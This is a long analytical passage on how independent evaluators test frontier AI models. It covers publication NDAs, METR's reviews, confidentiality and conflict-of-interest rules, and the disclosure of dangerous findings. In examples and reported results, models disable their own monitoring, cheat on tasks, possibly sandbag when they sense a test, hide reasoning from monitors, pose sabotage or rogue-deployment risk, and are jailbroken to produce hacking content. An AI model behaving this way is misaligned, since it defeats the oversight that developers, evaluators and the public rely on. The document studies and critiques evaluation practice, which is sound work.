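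The third excerpt is less restrictive, allowing an evaluator to publish non-commercial research without approval if the results come from a version that OpenAI has released to the public. OpenAI described a similar division when the Future of Life Institute surveyed developers about their testing. It said that evaluators who independently tested a deployed model could publish freely, but that results from before release were under NDA or needed prior approval. OpenAI had the final say over what went into its system cards, though it showed evaluators any summary of their work before publishing it.

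Other developers' answers to the survey show that a permissive publication policy can mean little. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, said that evaluators could publish without its approval once the model was released. It also said that it intended to share the model with some independent organisations but preferred not to name them, so outsiders cannot ask them whether they were free to publish. xAI answered that it had commissioned no independent testing before release.

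Under the third excerpt, confidentiality ends two years after each piece of information is disclosed. An evaluator that works with OpenAI for a long time might therefore be free to discuss information from its first month while information from its latest month is still confidential.

Trade secrets are an exception and stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. Broadly, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An unpublished training method would easily qualify, while an embarrassing test result probably shouldn't. But the excerpt doesn't specify who decides, and an evaluator that published over OpenAI's objection would risk a lawsuit from a much richer company.

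### Why a result can stay secret after launch

The supplier contract counts any model that OpenAI has not released by the evaluator's proposed publication date as a non-public model. This includes "versions and snapshots", and the outputs of such a model are confidential, as is any work product that came from using it. An invented example shows what the inclusion of snapshots can do:

- On 2 March 2026, OpenAI gives an evaluator a snapshot of a model still in training.
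- On 10 March, the evaluator reports that the snapshot switched off its own monitoring in 12 of 100 test runs.
- On 1 April, after further training, OpenAI supplies a second snapshot, which does this in none of 100 runs.
- On 20 April, OpenAI launches the second snapshot as its new model.
- On 4 May, the evaluator wants to publish both results.

OpenAI has released only the second snapshot, though most people would say that the model was public by 4 May. It may never release the first. The result of 12 in 100 is still confidential, so the evaluator can't publish it unless OpenAI agrees. If the evaluator also has the freedom described in the third excerpt, it can test the launched model through the public interface and publish the clean result without asking.

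Readers would then learn that the model had passed, but not that a closely related earlier snapshot had failed six weeks before launch. They would have no reason to ask whether the extra training had removed the behaviour or had only taught the model to recognise the test. OpenAI could reasonably reply that the first snapshot was unfinished and that it fixed the fault, which is the purpose of testing before release, but readers could judge that reply only if they knew about the fault.

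Under the two-year limit, the first result might stop being confidential on 10 March 2028, by which time OpenAI would probably have replaced the model several times. That date is uncertain because the limit runs from the "disclosure" of information, an odd term for something the evaluator discovered itself. If the same contract also required written approval, the evaluator might still need OpenAI's consent to publish the result after it stopped being confidential.

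### Telling a government

The third excerpt lets an evaluator make disclosures required by law or a court order. If the European Commission's AI Office, which has legal power over developers, issued a binding demand for the 10 March transcripts, the evaluator could hand them over. It would have to make diligent efforts to limit the disclosure and have the information treated as confidential, and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding.

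The evaluator could not rely on this exception if it decided on 10 March to warn the AI Office without being legally required to. None of the excerpts contains an exception for voluntary reports to a regulator, or to a government institute such as UK AISI. Under the published wording alone, the evaluator would therefore need OpenAI's permission to report a concern about the company. A clause that OpenAI didn't publish might allow such reports, and the law may protect some disclosures whatever a contract says.

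### Why developers want approval

OpenAI says that it reviews and approves publications to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. It also says that the NDAs enable it to share non-public information. A company would presumably tell an evaluator much less if it expected everything it said to be published.

Member companies of the Frontier Model Forum take a similar view of confidentiality. The Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) describes practices they use or have considered. It recommends giving evaluators "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting intellectual property such as training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also recommends that evaluators have strict rules for handling data and show that they can keep information safe before they receive it. The Forum warns that detailed documentation of a safeguard could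 help someone get around it.

These are good reasons to keep certain details out of a report, but they don't by themselves justify letting the company veto the whole report. The contract could instead let the company redact specific kinds of information, such as training methods and working jailbreaks. To prevent factual errors, the company needs only a chance to comment before publication, with the evaluator deciding whether to accept its corrections.

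A better argument for approval is that nobody can list every sensitive detail in advance, and a conclusion can sometimes reveal a secret. Suppose an evaluator sees a company's training plans and then predicts an unusually large jump in its models' abilities. A competitor could infer a good deal from the prediction alone. Even so, a contract could handle such cases by sending disputes to an independent reviewer.

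The objection to requiring a company's approval is that the company can use it to suppress bad news, or to delay it until after the launch, when few people are still interested. The Forum lists independent judgement among the marks of an effective assessment, but its report sets no terms on who may publish or what happens when the developer and the evaluator disagree. It leaves protocols for sharing findings to future work.

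Outsiders can read the reports that companies allowed evaluators to publish, but they can't count the ones that companies blocked. METR's 2025 work is especially useful because METR told readers about the review each publication went through. METR also takes no payment for these assessments.

### METR's reports on GPT-5 and gpt-oss

METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that greater access had helped to make the evaluation more meaningful than its evaluations of earlier models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. METR could examine the model's reasoning and had OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about whether anything in the model's training or design would make the test results misleading.

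The extra access produced some unflattering findings. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped to show that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, but also detected many cases of it cheating on tasks. METR concluded overall that GPT-5, and modest improvements on it, were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research or by copying themselves beyond human control.

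When a reader asked about redactions, Lucas Sato of METR listed what had come out of the GPT-5 report:

- details and specific wording from the assurance checklist
- some of the longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August

Sato said that none of this had changed METR's conclusions or tone. The list helps by showing readers that the cuts were limited. But readers can't tell whether OpenAI's exact answers on the checklist were as reassuring as the summary of them, and METR's confidence in its results depended partly on those answers.

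Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Its staff fine-tuned the model for dangerous work in biology and hacking, then measured whether it reached the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls "High" capability. METR was one of the outside groups that reviewed the method without repeating the experiments (METR, 2025).

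METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. One that METR considered urgent was to state clear criteria for deciding that a model had reached the High level. OpenAI first replied that it made a holistic judgement. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't tell METR what they were or how it had chosen them. METR published this exchange and said it hoped OpenAI would open its thresholds to outside scrutiny.

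OpenAI approved that criticism, which is some evidence that it didn't use its review simply to remove anything unwelcome. But it did ask METR to remove a reference to differences between the published research paper and an earlier draft, which METR had mentioned when discussing how OpenAI responded on the criteria. OpenAI considered the contents of its drafts confidential, so METR removed the comparison and told readers it had.

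Companies have an ordinary reason to keep drafts private, since people write more freely if nobody will quote their first attempt. METR also said its conclusions had not changed. But the missing passage concerned how OpenAI had responded to its reviewers on the point that still dissatisfied METR. Readers know the drafts differed in some relevant way but can't tell whether the difference was trivial.

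The scope of the work may have limited METR more than the redaction did. OpenAI asked only how to test better for catastrophic risks, and only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea. A developer that limits the scope this way has less need to edit the findings, because the most uncomfortable ones would fall outside the assignment.

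### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In October 2025, Anthropic published an assessment of the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would commit sabotage, meaning they would act on their own in ways that set up a later catastrophe. For instance, a model might secretly corrupt safety research or poison its successor's training data. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible and asked METR for an independent review.

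METR received the public and unredacted versions of the assessment, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, and written and spoken answers from staff. Anthropic asked METR to say publicly whether the redactions were fair. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the redactions were small and clearly marked, and covered matters such as how Anthropic filtered its training data and how its models differed from one another. METR agreed that this information was commercially sensitive or open to misuse.

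METR recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the redacted information about how it had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between its models, because METR's own view of Opus 4 depended on that information. Anthropic added some detail to the public version. METR could then tell readers that these were the only redactions that mattered to its assessment of the claims, which they could not have established without the full text.

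METR also reviewed the arguments and agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic was too confident in places. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning during complex tasks. METR replied that a model might have learned to act on bad aims almost automatically, without ever writing them in its reasoning trace, and that Anthropic's tests might miss this.

The review also uncovered a mistake. Training that penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning traces can make the traces less valuable, because the model may learn to leave incriminating thoughts out. Anthropic at first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the traces. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic revised parts of its report, and METR described the episode publicly.

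Under a mutual NDA, Anthropic had the right to review all this before publication. METR says that Anthropic made no changes and agreed to link to the review as it stood. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) said that they did not accept every concern in METR's review or the internal one, but preferred to publish rather than wait for agreement. When a dispute is about interpretation, letting both sides publish their views is sensible and makes a veto unnecessary.

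Confidentiality still limited METR's work. At first, only a small team at METR could see the material. The team needed permission to talk to Apollo Research about what Apollo had noticed while testing an early version of Opus 4. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its assurance checklist. It arranged to check them in private interviews with employees, but had completed only one by the time it published.

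The public also saw only the final version of the review. An earlier draft listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three and nine. Much of the reduction came from Anthropic fixing problems that METR had raised, which is a good outcome, but readers would learn more about how reliable Anthropic's first assessments are from the longer list.

### The right to block a conclusion

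METR was most explicit about the limits of these arrangements in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. METR's *Evaluation reports* dates the report to 19 November 2025, the day OpenAI published its contract excerpts. METR had sent OpenAI a draft five days earlier, so OpenAI did not delay this report. The report included some results from an early snapshot. OpenAI evidently does allow such results to be published, though these were harmless, since the snapshot failed the same two long programming tasks as the finished model.

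METR said in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check for confidential information and intellectual property, but would not decide what METR could conclude about safety. METR said it had made no changes that it considered problematic. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

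OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff both took part in the review. The communications staff may only have wanted to coordinate announcements, but they would not normally be the ones to check for trade secrets. An informal understanding also depends on the people who made it. New managers, or the same managers faced with a much worse report, could enforce the contract instead.

METR could avoid the approval process by testing models after release. Three of the nine evaluations it lists for 2025 had no company involvement, all of Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. But an evaluator that does this can't warn anyone before launch, and may lack the answers and reasoning traces that made the GPT-5 evaluation more informative.

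The 2025 publications show that OpenAI and Anthropic would approve specific, sometimes embarrassing criticism, but they are much weaker evidence of what either company would do with a very alarming report. A company can tolerate a lot of criticism in a review that agrees with its main conclusion. It would have the strongest motive to block a finding that a model was too dangerous to launch, and none of these reports made that finding. METR found low risk from GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the two Claude models, and it was not asked for a verdict on releasing gpt-oss.

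OpenAI still had a right of approval in 2026, when METR (2026) attached much the same notice to its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol. By then METR had tried other terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It considered those terms an improvement, even though companies could still redact their information or withdraw without public notice.

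## Late 2025 to early 2026: evaluators' own rules on secrecy and conflicts of interest

Between August 2025 and February 2026, METR, Apollo Research and a new association of evaluators published some of their own rules on secrecy and conflicts of interest. Evaluators have had to write such rules because their contracts cover only what they owe developers. The contracts don't cover what a researcher should do if a friend asks which company's model she is testing, or if she starts discussing a job with that company during the test.

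### One unreleased model inside METR

On 17 February 2026, METR described a system that sorts information into six confidentiality levels. The lowest is public, and the highest is open only to a small group inside the organisation. The system covers information about the models METR tests, its relationships with developers, its policy work and its funding. The level appears as a prefix on documents and chat channels, so staff don't have to remember how sensitive something is. They can't share a document outside METR unless someone has marked it for sharing.

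When a developer gives METR access to an unannounced model, METR generates an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff use only that name from then on. They call the company the "playful-panda lab", even when both people in the conversation know which company it is. This habit makes them less likely to let the real name slip in public.

Only the researchers working on the evaluation can send requests to playful-panda and see its answers. METR's agents, the programs that let a model use tools and work through a task, are normally public, and all its core staff can read the code that analyses the results. For each evaluation, METR makes a secret copy of both that only the project team can open, because a change made to suit one model, such as allowing much longer inputs, could reveal something about that model. Colleagues on other projects are not supposed to learn who made the model,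 what it can do or when METR is testing it.

METR trains new staff one to one to keep this information confidential. The training includes live mock questioning, with the kind of sensitive questions they might get at a conference, and METR gives them standard replies. It also logs and reviews lapses and near misses. Because the log depends on people reporting their own mistakes, METR encourages staff to flag possible lapses and recognises those who handle secrets carefully.

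### Less obvious leaks

In its policy, METR warns staff about several ways they could reveal a secret by accident. For example, a calendar entry with a company's name in its title may appear on the screen outside a meeting room, or people in the next room may overhear a sensitive discussion through a thin wall.

A truthful "no" can also reveal confidential information. A journalist might ask a METR researcher whether METR has access to the next model from each of three companies. If the researcher says no for two and declines to comment on the third, the journalist can guess that METR is testing the third company's model and that a release may be near. To prevent this, staff have to give the same reply whether or not METR has access.

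Prediction markets, where people bet on questions such as when a company will release its next model, cause a similar problem. A bet can move the market's odds, and other users may be able to see who placed it. If a METR employee bets heavily on a release in March, others will reasonably suspect that the employee has inside information. METR therefore lists forecasting on public markets as a risk whenever staff may have inside knowledge of the topic.

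### What the security certificate covers

METR also allows logins to most of its services only from approved devices, and it uses software to escalate any security alert left unresolved for 12 hours. These and other measures contributed to what METR calls its SOC 2 Type I certification.

SOC 2 is an American accounting framework for reviewing how organisations protect the data they hold. In a Type I review, an independent auditor judges whether an organisation's controls are suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II review also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. METR's Type I certificate is therefore evidence that its controls were suitably designed, but not that staff followed them afterwards. It is also not evidence that METR's findings are correct or its judgement independent.

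Two incidents in spring 2026 tested the system, and METR (2026) published an account of both that August. In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently disabled the login check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for the key to METR's general account with a model developer, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice, partly because its evaluations routinely involve heavy usage and strange error messages. Also, the developer had donated the credits, so METR had no bill to alert it.

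METR kept sensitive work separate, which limited the damage. The researcher had no access to unreleased models or confidential company information, so the stolen key worked only for public models.

The second incident is more worrying. In May, hackers who may have been looking for access to advanced models began probing METR's public systems. Around the same time, METR accidentally made it possible to search unpublished data through its public website for test transcripts. The database was supposed to contain only non-sensitive material, but METR had mistakenly included some sensitive material, a category that covers output from unreleased models and hidden reasoning traces. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR took the search tool offline and paid a reward. METR found no sign that the hackers had discovered the flaw or seen any unpublished data.

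Codenames and secret copies of code can't protect a transcript that is saved to the wrong database. The attack also gives developers good reason to be cautious, because a small organisation with access to several companies' unreleased models is an attractive target. METR has since hired a security lead and moved its public websites onto separate infrastructure. It showed its account of the incidents to several AI companies before publishing it, and made minor wording changes in response to their comments.

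### Apollo Research's precautions about its own work

METR's rules mainly protect information that others entrust to it. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, published on 26 November 2025, also covers the risk that Apollo's own research could be misused. For example, research on how models deceive their testers might help someone build a model that deceives them better.

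Apollo follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving sensitive information to as few people as practical. Every new project starts at the strictest privacy level, and anyone who wants to relax it has to justify the change. If nobody classifies a project, it stays private. The drawback is that useful and harmless results may also stay private because nobody took the time to argue for releasing them.

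When Apollo shares its work, it can choose how widely, weighing the benefits of sharing each project against the risks. It calls this "differential publishing." For instance, it might give a developer the full results and publish a version without the hazardous detail.

Apollo also promises never to actively train models for catastrophically dangerous behaviour. This could rule out some informative tests, probably including ones like OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss for hacking and dangerous biology. But it also means Apollo never creates a dangerous model that someone could steal or accidentally release. That seems a sensible trade-off for a small organisation, especially after METR's experience in May. The word "catastrophically" presumably still allows milder experiments, such as training a model to cheat on harmless tasks to see whether a test detects it.

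### What staff know but can't say

METR restricts what its staff say about developers, even when they don't mention a particular model. According to METR's policy, staff may use only public information in these comments. An employee may say that a company's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends, or that METR found one company's model better at autonomous tasks than another's. Outside official communications, employees should avoid sweeping statements such as "no lab currently has anything close to being able to do this task".

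This rule is sensible. A remark like that is interesting mainly because the speaker may have seen unreleased models, and it would reveal something about all of them. Even if the employee had relied only on published results, listeners might assume otherwise.

The drawback is that people with unusually good information can't correct public misunderstandings. For example, legislators might be planning on the assumption that AI models won't be able to do a certain kind of hacking for years, when a METR researcher has just watched an unreleased model do it. Unless public evidence already contradicts the legislators' assumption, the researcher has to keep quiet until METR can publish something officially.

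METR did publish some of its private knowledge in the *Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how it got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information such as how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. No METR employee could have said this in an interview based on what they had seen. But the assessment covered February and March 2026, and METR published it on 19 May, so the public learned about the risk weeks or months later. The public may never learn about findings that a company refuses to release.

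When METR can publish, it still has to decide how much to interpret the results for readers. In its notes on scientific communication, METR (2025) discussed a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although they had expected to work faster. METR considered emphasising that people misjudge how much AI helps them, because the evidence for this finding was stronger and METR thought it more likely to hold in other settings. It also worried that readers would take the slowdown to mean that AI was not very capable, which many of its own researchers did not believe. It reported the slowdown prominently anyway, because it had measured a real effect and the result was in some tension with its earlier research.

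METR thought that emphasising only the lesson it believed in would mislead people whenever that lesson was wrong, but that hurried readers might misunderstand the data if it simply presented them. It tried to give an accurate account at every length, from a single sentence to the full paper, so that readers who doubted the summary could check the details.

METR said it was free to publish the programmer study because it is an independent nonprofit with no intellectual property or profit to protect. Readers can't check all the details of a confidential assessment, so they have to rely more on METR's judgement. That makes it more important to know who funds METR and where its staff might work next.

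### Who pays the evaluator

Apollo Research generally asks its clients to pay a fair market price for its work. It argues that evaluation should become a mature industry and that evaluators deserve fair compensation, though it is open to other arrangements in future. It refuses any job where payment depends on the outcome, as well as general grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Outsiders can judge a fee for a defined piece of work more easily than a gift with no clear purpose.

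Refusing outcome-dependent pay removes the most blatant incentive to flatter a client, but not the fear of losing the next fee.

METR avoids that problem by taking no payment from developers for its assessments. Its donation page says it also cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Otherwise, wealthy employees could provide the money that METR wouldn't take from their employer. The rule doesn't mention former employees or outside investors, who may have just as much money at stake. Developers also give METR non-cash help, such as the free credits that the attacker spent in March. METR could do without some of this help, but large-scale testing would be much more expensive without it.

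OpenAI takes a third approach by offering payment to all its outside assessors, who can decline it. The offer therefore isn't a reward for friendly evaluators, but those who accept are no less dependent on the money.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes philanthropy as too unpredictable and too small to support the field. METR's $71 million in commitments suggests this is no longer true of the best-known evaluator, though it may still be true of others. Donors can also have interests in AI companies. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that evaluators are closely tied to the AI industry through billionaires and their foundations. Readers need to know about such ties to take them into account, even though the ties don't prove that anyone softened a report.

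The Tech Policy Press proposal would have leading developers pay into a common fund, starting with members of the Frontier Model Forum. An evaluator would then depend less on money from any one company it criticised. But the Forum is the developers' own association, so evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) suggested a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. In October 2026, CNBC still listed evaluators' funding among the unanswered questions.

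### AEF-1, a shared minimum

To set a common minimum for evaluators' rules, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, published a standard called AEF-1. Transluce's *Governance* page dates it to 4 December 2025. The standard runs to about 19 pages and includes a checklist that evaluators use to report the conditions they worked under. Bak-Coleman quotes or describes several of its provisions on independence:

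- The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest that are relevant to the evaluation.
- These disclosures include any ownership stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator.
- The evaluator must state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

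Only the first of these forbids anything. An evaluator with a serious conflict of interest can satisfy the other three by disclosing it.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September, links to Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters of AEF-1. The letter's more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, endorsed its own conditions but did not sign up to AEF-1. The letter also calls for conditions like those in AEF-1 to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced". Evaluators complete the AEF-1 checklist themselves, so its value depends on their honesty and on how well the questions are written.

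Bak-Coleman argues that the questions are badly written. The employment question covers only people who work for the developer while evaluating it, so it misses those who left recently or are about to join. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. He cites METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, in which METR accurately answered "No" to the employment question while one evaluator was discussing a job there. He also points out that the *Frontier Risk Report*'s checklist didn't show that one contributor had recently left OpenAI.

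His information about the job talks comes from the disclosures METR published with the assessment, so METR seems to have revealed more than the checklist question required. Both cases also appear to fall under AEF-1's general requirement to disclose potential conflicts. The simplest remedy would be to add questions about recent employment, past consulting and job offers, which would be little work for evaluators.

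Deciding when someone should step aside is harder. Banning everyone who had worked for a developer in the past four years would exclude many of the people who best understand how its models work. Recusal is easier during job negotiations, because a colleague can usually take over or the candidate can wait. Apollo recuses anyone it considers to have a financial interest in the organisation it is evaluating. That would cover an employee who owns shares, and arguably one with a pending job offer, though Apollo's published norms don't define "financial interest".

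AEF-1 also doesn't explicitly stop a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. This could matter for Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI named it as an assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still has a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't prevent the assessment. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Bak-Coleman contrasts AEF-1 with the rules of two American heart associations, which let an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer discuss a product but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

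The Forum's September letter is stricter on this point. It would bar embedded evaluators from being owned or governed by any frontier AI company, including a competitor of the one they assess. They also shouldn't have other significant commercial business with such companies. Accenture, a consultancy with commercial ties to Anthropic, would struggle to meet that condition. The letter doesn't rule out fees, as long as they don't depend on the findings.

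Bak-Coleman goes further and says that AEF-1 makes captured evaluations look independent. His examples show gaps in disclosure. They don't show evaluators changing their conclusions to please a company, but conflict-of-interest rules usually apply without proof of wrongdoing.

He also points out that neither AEF-1 nor any other rule that evaluators adopt for themselves can deal with their fear of losing future access. The letter therefore asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and calls for funding that continues even after a critical report.

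### Transluce's terms with OpenAI

Transluce has its own independence and transparency policy, but it still has to negotiate its working conditions with developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on 13 November 2026, set out the terms for a six-week review of how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and temporary workspace.

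OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It has good reason to check people who will work with its secrets. But screening for conflicts also lets OpenAI help judge whether its own assessors are impartial, and it might treat past criticism of the company as a conflict. It would be safer to leave the security check to OpenAI and let Transluce or an independent reviewer judge conflicts.

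Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. It plans to use AEF-1 to document its working conditions, and to report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined. It can also say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce's staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement prevents Transluce from publishing any results about such models. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

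## 2025 to 2026: what to publish when a finding is dangerous

Codenames and conflict-of-interest rules help an evaluator keep other people's secrets, but they don't cover its own findings that could hurt someone if published. Most of the detailed guidance on handling such findings appeared between August 2025 and July 2026.

### Capabilities, safeguards and deception

How much an evaluator should publish depends on what it has found. If a model has a dangerous capability, such as correcting a novice's mistakes in growing a virus, the developer can reduce the risk by adding safeguards or delaying the release, and governments and biosecurity specialists can prepare defences if they hear early enough. Someone who wants to grow the virus would benefit most from the model's correct answers. The public can judge the risk without those answers, but it needs to know how hard the questions were, how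 well human experts did on them, and whether the model's safeguards were on during the test.

A safeguard failure is different because the developer can usually repair it. Until then, anyone with an account could use the attack, so even a hint about how it works may do harm. After the repair, most of the danger is gone unless rival products have the same weakness. Readers then need to know how much skill and time the attack took, how long the flaw could be exploited, and whether anyone besides the developer checked the repair.

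Publishing is much less risky when the finding is that a model deceives people. A transcript of a model lying about its work is little use to a terrorist. Only the developer can retrain the model, but businesses that use it can limit what they let it do if they know it deceives people. Publishing test scenarios and methods could contaminate future tests or help people misuse deception research, but those risks hardly justify withholding how often the model deceived its testers.

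### What to report and what to leave out

The Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to report why they ran a test, how they ran it, which model and settings they used, how uncertain the result is, and any conflicts of interest. Uncertainty matters a lot when the result is alarming. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%. A newer model that answers 87 correctly may be no more capable, so an evaluator shouldn't announce that the danger has grown because of a four-question difference.

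The institute recommends that evaluators withhold test items about weapons and cyberattacks, because detailed questions with correct answers can amount to instructions. Evaluators can instead describe how they made and checked the questions, and perhaps add harmless invented examples. They should also withhold anything that would help a reader repeat a jailbreak. The institute thinks evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of the test set to prevent contamination, since a developer could use even a modest sample to generate similar training data.

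How much detail to give depends on the audience. The developer may need everything, including the exact wording of an attack. Governments and oversight bodies can receive sensitive material under suitable controls, while the public gets enough to understand the result. For example, an evaluator that gets past a new model's biological-weapons filter might send the developer its full transcripts and tell a government institute how the attack worked. It could tell the public how many hours the attack took and whether the developer has fixed the filter.

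This is sensible advice, but it assumes the evaluator decides what to publish. If the contract requires the developer's prior approval, the developer can insist on withholding far more than the institute recommends.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed a narrower best-practice document in July 2026. The document covers automatically graded tests, mostly of capability. It excludes red-teaming and tests of how a model tends to behave, which are the tests most likely to reveal a jailbreak or deception. The network's only advice on secrecy is to consider keeping test questions or answers private to prevent contamination.

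The network's advice on record-keeping is more useful for dangerous findings. It says evaluators should keep full logs of what the model received and produced, along with its exact version and settings. They should also record whether its safeguards were on and any attempts to get around them, including the methods and results. An evaluator can follow this advice and still leave a jailbreak out of its public report. If someone later questions the omission, an independent reviewer can read the log. But logs can leak, and in May 2026 METR accidentally exposed some of its own transcripts.

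### STREAM's blacked-out examples

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned similar principles into a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. The group includes staff from METR and SecureBio, and it consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria for the safety documents that developers publish with new models, and a grader gives full, half or no credit for each.

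Under one criterion, the developer should report what score would show that a model has, or lacks, the dangerous ability, and whether it decided this before the test. McCaslin and colleagues give an example in which science students without specialist training score 60% on questions about fixing laboratory problems. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert-level skill. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has that skill, so more testing is needed. A developer that sets these thresholds in advance can't see a score of 65% and then decide that only 70% would have been worrying.

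STREAM also calls for at least one sample question and answer, with most of the words blacked out if necessary. In an example about modifying a pathogen, McCaslin and colleagues remove the pathogen's name, the genetic change and every step of the procedure, leaving nothing useful to an attacker. Readers still learn that the procedure had four steps and was about 600 words long, and that the question was of roughly average difficulty for the test. They can therefore see that the model had to write a long technical protocol, which is much harder than picking an answer from a list.

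A developer that can't safely reveal even that much can still get credit if it shows the missing details to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party confirms the relevant point in the published report. This may take little extra work, since *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with such institutes.

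STREAM grades the report, not the test, so a developer can score well by honestly describing a bad test. But its criteria also cover how long people had to interpret the results before release and whether there were notable disagreements about what the results meant. A developer can disclose both without revealing anything hazardous, and doing so would greatly help readers judge how much to trust its conclusion.

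### OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that evaluators state the claim they are testing, describe the tasks and the exact system, and give the time and computing budget. It also recommends that they explain how they got the model to perform at its best and how they checked for misleading results.

Several of its examples show how a missing detail can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is:

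- METR at first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After METR discounted the runs in which the model had cheated, the estimate fell to about six.
- UK AISI found that a tenfold increase in the computing budget improved performance on a hacking test by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. A report on a cheaper test could seriously underestimate a well-funded attacker.
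- Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if a high score might stop its release. It answered correctly anyway. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison condition.

Apollo's correct-answer rate would have been reassuring by itself, and readers could not have known that the model might have been behaving better than usual.

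The playbook also reports a serious failure of GPT-5.5's safeguards. UK AISI's testers found a single method that got the model to produce forbidden hacking content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model used tools. OpenAI reports how widely the attack worked and what sort of software the testers built for it, but withholds the wording, which is reasonable. However, OpenAI doesn't say in the playbook whether it has since blocked the method, which is what a worried reader would most want to know.

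OpenAI makes all the recommended details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns" but doesn't say who decides when a concern is serious enough. The contract excerpts it published in 2025 gave it the right to approve much of what evaluators could publish. The playbook therefore describes a good report but doesn't guarantee that evaluators will be free to publish one. Its guidance is weakest on misalignment, which would include deception, because a footnote leaves open how outsiders should evaluate claims about it. Evaluators usually have the least reason to keep these findings secret.

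### How coordinated disclosure works

An evaluator also has to decide whom to tell first. Security researchers have long experience of this with software, and the usual procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The finder confirms the flaw and records how to reproduce it.
2. The finder privately tells whoever can fix it.
3. The recipient acknowledges the report, checks it and judges how serious the flaw is.
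4. The recipient repairs the flaw while both sides keep the details secret. Ideally, the finder then tests the repair.
5. The two sides agree on a date, and one or both of them publish.

If several companies have the same flaw, someone has to warn them all before publication, often a coordinating body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.

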